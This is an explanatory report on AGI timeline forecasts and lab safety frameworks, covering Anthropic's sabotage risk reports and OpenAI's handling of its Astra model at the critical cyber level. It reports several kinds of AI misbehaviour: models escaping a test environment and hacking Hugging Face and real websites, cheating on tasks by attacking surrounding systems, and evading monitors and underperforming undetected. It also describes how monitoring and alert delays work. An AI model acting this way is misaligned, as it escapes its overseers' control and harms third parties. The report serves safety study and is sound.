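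Kokotajlo and several co-authors, who work at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, have since built a numerical model with these milestones:

1. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is good enough that a lab would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
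3. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Automated coders let a lab build and run experiments faster, which leads to better algorithms and better models. Those models have better *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. This is a quantitative version of the runaway research loop in the labs' threat models.

The date of the first milestone depends heavily on how useful AI coding tools are already. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*, and the gain *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

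*d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

months. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up of 4, from an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Current speed-up of 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
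| Current speed-up of 1.04, the bottom of that range | April 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |

The evidence about current coding tools alone moves the forecast date by two and a half years. METR thinks its measured range is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a study that might deny them access to it. Survey estimates are probably too high. A lab can reduce this uncertainty by running a careful trial on its own staff, but it cannot use such a trial to determine the speed-up an Automated Coder would need.

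The full model can also date the first milestone using METR's time horizon or AI companies' revenue, but neither measure has an obvious threshold. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an earlier write-up, projects that revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031. Nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI, and a threshold of $10 trillion would make the date more than a year and a half earlier.

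### How the modellers have changed their dates

The team has revised its forecasts in both directions. Eli Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, partly because the team corrected its timelines model. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 at the end of 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

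These were the three authors' forecasts for an Automated Coder in August 2026, assuming labs would go as fast as technically feasible.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their 90 percent dates are 40 years apart, but their 10 percent dates differ by only five months.

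Three months later, the team moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The team took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (close to 2<sup>0.8</sup>). All its members now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

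| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much each gain in general ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in staff members' estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 |

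Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The February date is the weakest forecast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. To match METR's estimate, the authors kept only the rare simulated futures with a speedup that large. That is reasonable if the estimate is right, but when a model gives a measurement such low odds, either may be wrong, so an assessor should give some weight to both.

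METR's measurement is itself very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other labs. If AI again accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, the same calculation puts AI's contribution between 1.08 and 2.3. Including other labs' models gives 1.3, which would have been much less surprising.

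### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared their 2025 scenario with events, calculating a pace for each number it had predicted. At a pace of 75 percent, change that took nine months in the scenario took twelve in reality. The overall pace was about 65 percent in February 2026. The team raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July, and to between 70 and 90 percent in August.

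If progress runs at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would last from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors warn against only extending the dates in proportion, because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down, while automated research would speed progress up.

An average can also hide the prediction that matters most. The blog Second Thoughts notes that, in the forecasters' own grading, the speed-up from AI coding tools was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. Much of the 65 percent came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak measures of how useful AI is. One of the forecasters replied that lab revenue, another real-world measure, had since overtaken the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead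 of the scenario. If both assessments are right, the model's most important number went from far behind to ahead within a year, which is a good reason to check it more often than once a quarter.

### What labs say about timing

Labs have information that outsiders lack, including results from unreleased models and plans for computing power. In its safety plan, Google DeepMind considers it plausible that AI will reach the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults by 2030. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible "as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate or otherwise dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent.

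Only Clark's statement is strictly a forecast. Google DeepMind and Anthropic say "plausible", which could mean 5 percent or 40 percent, so a missed date would not prove either of them wrong. Anthropic's statement is also easier to meet because of its "or", since a dramatic speed-up would be enough even if people still did part of the work.

Labs have a commercial motive to forecast early dates for AGI, just as they do to issue dramatic warnings. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". But an early date can also cost a lab money, because it invites regulation and may oblige the lab to apply its own expensive safeguards. A lab close to one of its capability thresholds therefore has reason to make bold claims about its progress to investors and more cautious ones in its safety reports.

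Some statements about timing carry risks for the people who make them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They cited this in asking for tools to slow the field down, which would be unlikely to help their employers' sales. Cotra reports that Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold appeared in its filing for a share offering. A company that misleads investors in such a filing risks lawsuits. Independent forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project campaigns for slower AI development, and a reputation for predicting early dates brings it attention.

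### Forecasts that came too late and too early

Forecasts about mathematics missed by the widest margin. AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow.

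LEAP's experts did only slightly better. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. If the chance was the same every year, that is about 6 percent a year, which implies that they thought a solution by September 2026 was unlikely. Todd had given a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
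|---|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*: numerical predictions for 2025 | About 65 to 75% of the predicted pace | Too fast |
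| Geoffrey Hinton: AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Did not happen | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Did not happen | Too fast |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | Did not happen | Too fast |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Happened | None |

Most panellists gave lower forecasts than Todd for the two tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

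The last four rows come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, four of which had missed by being too early. Five predictions are too few to show how often bold predictions fail, and the site picks the most prominent ones. Some misses were much closer than others. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, so Amodei's prediction was early by perhaps a year or two, at least for his own company. Todd suggests that when a lab's chief executive promises something in six months, it usually takes between six and 18 months.

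Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how quickly it would replace people at work. Revenue is an exception, since it depends on real use but still exceeded most forecasts. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

An assessor should not correct for this record by simply moving every expert date earlier. Todd attributes many of the misses to a single uncertainty. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and it did. Misses that share a cause are closer to one mistake than to several, and progress could unexpectedly slow next time.

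### Why an AGI date is hard to score

FrontierMath has a fixed set of questions and a published score, so a forecast about it can be checked on a known date. Forecasts of AGI can't be checked this way. When an Astral Codex Ten reader tried to arrange a bet on AI doing half of all knowledge work, the two sides first had to agree on what "knowledge work" meant and whether jobs created in the meantime would count. LEAP avoids this problem by letting its panellists vote, but the voting may still be going on in 2099.

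Even a clear result would be only weak evidence of forecasting skill, because there is only one AGI date to score. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 25 percent chance by the end of 2027 and another gives 5 percent. If AGI does not arrive by then, the first will have given that outcome 75 percent and the second 95 percent, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only 0.95 / 0.75, or about 1.3. If they gave the same two probabilities on each of ten independent questions and none of the events happened, the ratio would be (0.95 / 0.75)<sup>10</sup>, or about 11. Named tests can supply ten questions within a year or two, although related tests count as fewer than ten independent questions.

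Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few forecasts have resolved to judge which forecasters are reliable. Forecasters' scores on short-term questions are the best substitute, but they may not predict accuracy on longer-term ones. A forecaster can be excellent at predicting benchmark results and still be wrong about how much judgment, memory or reliability a model needs beyond what benchmarks measure.

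### The dispute over what sets the pace

Some researchers doubt that knowing when AGI will arrive would help much in predicting when its effects will. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard the technology as transformative. But they maintain Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier view that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms. For example, a drug that AI designs in a week still needs years of clinical trials. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that adoption lags decades behind invention in safety-critical uses.

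They also question the forecasts of runaway research, because most tests of AI research ability use tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Results from ordinary office work are more mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met 65 percent of the standards on average. In an earlier attempt, a colleague found that AI failed all of his tasks.

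The argument fits the GDP and employment record well but is less reassuring about research inside a lab, where METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Slow organisational change can make the safety problem worse, because defenders are organisations too. A project using Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks, and Anthropic reports that the difficulty in cyber defence has already moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them fast enough. A hospital, for example, has to schedule, test and install every fix, because an attacker needs only one unfixed vulnerability. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions change slowly, society needs to start preparing its defences before the lab starts preparing its own.

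Kapoor and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they regard making individual models safe as only one part of the defence. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. For an assessor, this means forecasting both when a model will have each dangerous ability and when the people it threatens will be ready.

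### Planning with a distribution of dates

Averaging experts' medians to get a planning date is usually a mistake. Suppose a lab started building a safeguard in August 2026 that takes 18 months to build and has to be ready before an Automated Coder arrives. The lab will finish in February 2028. The average of the three AI Futures medians from August 2026 is December 2028, which seems to leave ten months to spare.

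The full distributions give a different picture. Drawing straight lines between each author's dates gives the chance that the Automated Coder comes first.

| Forecast | Chance that the safeguard is late |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 54% |
| Halstead | 32% |
| Lifland | 20% |
| Average of the three | 35% |

The lab should average the probabilities rather than the dates. A lab that accepts a 10 percent chance of being late is already too late on all three forecasts. Even on Lifland's, which has the latest dates, it would have had to start in December 2025. If a lab sceptical of these forecasts gives their average a weight of only one third, and assumes for the other two thirds that an Automated Coder cannot arrive before February 2028, its chance of being late is still 12 percent, above the 10 percent it accepts.

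Before combining forecasts, an assessor has to check that they concern the same event under the same conditions. LEAP's 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 refer to different events. LEAP's date is for a system that outperforms excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a panel must agree that the system exists. The AI Futures Project's date is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs to excel only at AI research. The AI Futures dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so a lab that plans to pause should read them as the dates that would apply if the pause failed.

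Forecasts also go out of date quickly, as the revisions between August and November show. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and deciding in advance which observations would force a change of plan. One trigger they suggest is AI automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a date would move if investment fell or governments intervened. A lab could ask such questions about its own decisions, such as how much later a threshold would arrive if it stopped using its newest model for research.

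## Preparing safeguards and acting when a threshold may have been crossed

A forecast gives a lab a date by which it needs safeguards and a convincing argument that they are good enough. The lab also needs a rule for what to do when test results are worrying but nobody is certain yet that a model has crossed the threshold.

### Writing the safety argument early

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "this model will not sabotage the lab", into narrower ones, with evidence for each, so that a critic can identify any step that fails. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required any model that crossed a threshold for AI research to have a similar "affirmative case" about the risks from misaligned goals.

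Anthropic had never prepared a complete case of this kind and knew of no example from another frontier developer, so it wrote one for practice about Claude Opus 4, a model that had not crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted to find the difficulties, and the gaps in the company's safety work, before the policy required such a case. They called it a risk report because it described the level of risk without claiming to meet a fixed limit. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* calls it the first time a model developer had made something like a safety case.

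Anthropic (2025) rested much of the argument on three claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

In one test of the second claim, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When it reasoned in writing first, it always revealed the side task.

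Anthropic then examined nine routes by which a model could set up a later catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping with its own weights and misleading government officials. For each route it weighed the model's abilities, its apparent goals and the chance that people would notice and respond. It was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of company secrets, the route least directly connected to catastrophe. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because its staff did not understand the routes well enough to agree on one.

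METR, which saw an unredacted draft and other internal evidence, agreed that the risk was low, but its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR thought a model could learn to pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, and that Opus 4 might have behaved well in some alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. It also found that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

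A model's ability to hide its goals would weaken the third claim as well as the second, because much of the evidence about its goals comes from tests that are valid only if it cannot hide them. Suppose each claim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three claims are wrong is 0.1 percent. If an error in the second claim raises the chance of an error in the third to 50 percent, the chance that all three are wrong rises to 0.5 percent.

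The review also led Anthropic to correct parts of the report. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR had few ways to check the company's other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but had completed only one interview when it published.

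### How long a safety argument lasts

Anthropic listed changes that would put the pilot's argument in doubt for a later model. Four of them show how specific the list was.

| What the argument assumed | What would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | A new model gets at least 5 times as much reinforcement learning, or an equivalent gain from its earlier training |
| The alignment tests still work | Reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress |
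| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of a risky deployment |
| People take part in critical safety work | The model does nearly all of it, and no expert routinely reviews it in depth |

Because of the condition on reasoning, the argument holds for about three months at the pace of early 2025, or six weeks at double that pace. By the time Anthropic published the pilot, it had newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the argument did not cover.

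Anthropic wrote another sabotage report in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) also reviewed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted its conclusion but pointed out that its strongest arguments were about what the model couldn't do, so they would weaken as models improved. Those arguments have begun to weaken. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours is far beyond "tens of minutes", and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. Safety cases for models like these have to rely more on evidence about how the model tends to behave, and on containment that would hold if that evidence were wrong.

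A lab can turn a list of assumptions like the pilot's into a schedule by forecasting when each one will fail and starting to gather replacement evidence before then. Following METR's advice to predict each model's performance in advance would help, because the lab could judge from its prediction errors how far to trust the schedule.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which its policy now requires every three to six months, are less forward-looking. Mowshowitz notes that the August 2026 report assesses misalignment only in present models, including the unreleased Model 2. He would like such reports to project the risks of future models and to say where the company is on pace to handle them, though he mostly accepts the omission given that the report is already 186 pages long. A report can describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report is published six months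 later and time horizons double every four months, horizons could grow by a factor of 3.4 between the date the first report describes and the publication of the second. Anthropic also promises separate analyses of significantly riskier models that appear between reports, but these also cover only existing models.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic does set future dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding. It logs changes to these goals. The table shows the status of the main goals on October 19, 2026. Two of the original dates come from Mowshowitz's summary of the roadmap's first version.

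| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy roadmap for governments | July 1, 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's view |
| Build prototypes of a highly secure research environment and a check on where model outputs come from | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | "Broadly" met |
| Keep Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended character, up to date and test models against it | October 1, 2026 | Retired |
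| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outside bug hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Met early |
| Investigate cyberattacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Record all critical AI development work and use AI to check it | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Complete most of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
| Propose how governments can support independent evaluators inside labs | December 15, 2026 | New |
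| Propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | New |

The best-documented success is in finding weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system to look for ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders who had competed for rewards. Across 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days, while the competitions took weeks or months. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and only for biological weapons.

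The prototypes also provided information needed to forecast lead times. In May, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October, it had run real workloads in prototype environments to measure lost productivity and had identified the systems that would take longest to change. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not done comparable work on physical security.

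Anthropic retired the constitution goal partly because checking samples of training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic had also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. The roadmap's only remaining dated alignment goal is a promise to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of deploying models trained on them.

Anthropic had expected to meet most of its goals by early 2027, which it considered the earliest plausible date for automated research. But it declared its AI-research threshold met on November 10, 2026, seven weeks before two of the unmet goals were due and almost eight months before the main security deadline. If progress ran at twice its ordinary pace, that period of almost eight months would bring more than 15 months' worth of advances.

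### Acting when nobody can rule a threshold out

A lab can apply safeguards once it has shown that a model has crossed a threshold, or as soon as it can no longer show that the model is below it. The second rule is more cautious, since uncertainty is enough reason to act, and it makes sense when failing to notice a crossed threshold would be much worse than a false alarm.

Suppose that holding a model back while adding safeguards costs $100 million, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model without those safeguards has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage, an expected loss of $2 billion.

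| Chance that the model has crossed | Cost of acting | Expected loss from not acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $20 million |
| 5% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $400 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $1 billion |

The lab should act whenever the chance of a crossing is above 5 percent. If it waited until a crossing was more likely than not, it would be accepting an expected loss ten times the cost of acting. More generally, if acting costs *C*, a miss costs *L* on average and the safeguards prevent a share *e* of that loss, the lab should act when the probability of a crossing exceeds

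*C* / (*eL*)

Safeguards that stop only half the damage raise the break-even point to 10 percent.

No test can bring the probability to zero, so a lab that uses the words "cannot rule out" must still decide how small a chance counts as ruled out. That decision depends partly on whose losses the lab counts. A lab pays the whole cost of a delay, but other people would suffer most of the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic. If the lab would bear only a tenth of the loss, its private break-even probability rises from 5 percent to 50 percent. The lab then has a financial reason to wait for proof when society would want it to act sooner.

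Anthropic used the cautious rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 protections. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons, though it had not established this. The protections include filters on dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users, continual searches for ways around the filters, and tighter security for the weights. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard that same month to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters.

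By February 2026, Anthropic was saying that its most powerful models had this ability. Even if Opus 4 lacked it, the company had working protections before the later models required them.

### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI faced the same decision at a higher level of danger. On the night of August 6, 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day. As OpenAI defines it, a model is at that level if it can do either of two things without human help:

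- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model that it treated as High, one level below Critical |
| July | Found that models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face; stopped some research work |
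| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week halt in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was at the critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The pauses covered different kinds of work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each workload before resuming it. From August 7 it also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. The two-week halt affected reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The largest run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold longer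 while OpenAI used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development for safety. Fortune also reports that the company's framework had committed it to pausing model development at the critical level. The halt was partial, and work that met the new requirements continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says of OpenAI and Anthropic at that point that "neither is stopping".

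OpenAI's new safeguards isolated its research systems more strictly from one another and from the internet, and extended automatic monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If those models used half of a lab's computing power, monitoring them would use another 10 percent of the total.

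OpenAI also built the cautious rule into its daily operations. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern, so a model could keep acting for about an hour before anyone stopped it.

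### What OpenAI concluded at release

Further tests supported a firm finding, where the earlier conclusion had been "cannot rule out". Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

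OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into harmful cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added automatic filters, restrictions on risky accounts, and monitoring that can stop a task.

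To test whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but even zero failures in 100 tests would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 3 percent. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

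OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI saw this mostly when it had instructed the model to hide, and found Astra better behaved overall.

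OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether that was long enough, because OpenAI designed most of the safeguards, set the standard for them and decided that they met it.

### What the forecast left out

OpenAI listed cyberattacks among its main concerns in 2023 and published a critical level for them that December, more than two and a half years before Astra reached it. But the company left gaps in the security of its research environments until July 2026. It focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of frontier models and large training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI had not applied them in its research environments.

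The company had foreseen the ability but not where it would first cause trouble. In its threat models, it had given much attention to criminals using a finished product, but the break-in came from AI models taking a test. A lab can forecast when models will be able to hack hardened systems and still not know which of its own computers to isolate.

OpenAI also had a usable warning in February, when it treated a released model as High, six months before it could no longer rule out Critical. It restarted its largest run less than two months after the July incident, so if it had started work on the main protections in February, they would probably have been in place by summer. The company had done better in biology, where it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts in June 2025, as its models approached the High level.

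In 2023 OpenAI was watching several kinds of danger and could not have known that hacking would reach the critical level first. But isolating research systems would also have helped against most of the other dangers, including theft of the weights and a model that copies itself. Anthropic had a similar problem. Mowshowitz reports that it ran an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

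A lab can guard against this by requiring specific safeguards when a model reaches an early warning level. For example, once a model reaches High, the lab could have 60 days to put all research under strict isolation, with a named person responsible and training paused if the work is late. This requirement does not depend on anyone correctly predicting when a model will reach the critical level.

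### Pausing alone

OpenAI's halt lasted two weeks, but competitors could overtake a lab that paused for a year. Anthropic gave this risk as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would stop training and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable, but the new version contains no such general commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research.

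The earlier promise always had exceptions. GovAI explains that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now openly makes its promises depend on what competitors do.

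| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model at the AI-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors at that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
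| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

Mowshowitz thinks the situation in the last row is the most likely. The promises in the first two rows will rarely apply, because they require good evidence about rivals' unreleased models and safety work, which companies keep secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

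The policy's argument against pausing alone depends on how much a pause would increase the risk from rivals, but the policy includes no estimate of this. Suppose a careful lab adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe and its rival adds 3. If the careful lab pauses and the rival's risk stays the same, the total falls from 4 points to 3. If the rival gains customers and researchers and its risk rises to 3.5, the pause still reduces the total. The pause does harm only if the rival's risk rises above 4. A long pause could conceivably cause an increase that large by giving the rival control of the field, but a pause of a few weeks seems unlikely to. The argument is therefore a better reason to refuse an open-ended promise to pause than to drop promises of shorter pauses.

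GovAI worries that Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, since breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. But GovAI already doubted that the company would have paused, and it thinks that keeping the promise along with its exceptions would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Under the new policy, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision to proceed in which such an argument plays a major role.

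Mowshowitz is more critical. He objects that the company can now release a finished model without it passing a fixed test, and that nothing in the new policy ensures that the company keeps the practical ability to pause. A lab needs to plan for a pause in advance if its customers depend on daily service and it has to pay for computing power under contract. It could estimate the cost of stopping for two weeks, three months and a year, decide which work would continue, and rehearse the two-week pause.

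Withholding a model from release does not by itself eliminate the risk. Anthropic chose not to release Model 2 but used it internally and, Axios reports, did not broadly slow its development work. In the same August report, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### Pausing together

If a long pause harms a lab because its competitors keep going, a rule that binds every leading lab would remove much of that harm. In July 2026, the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before they could agree on a slowdown, because no country is likely to hold back its own companies unless it can check that other countries are doing the same.

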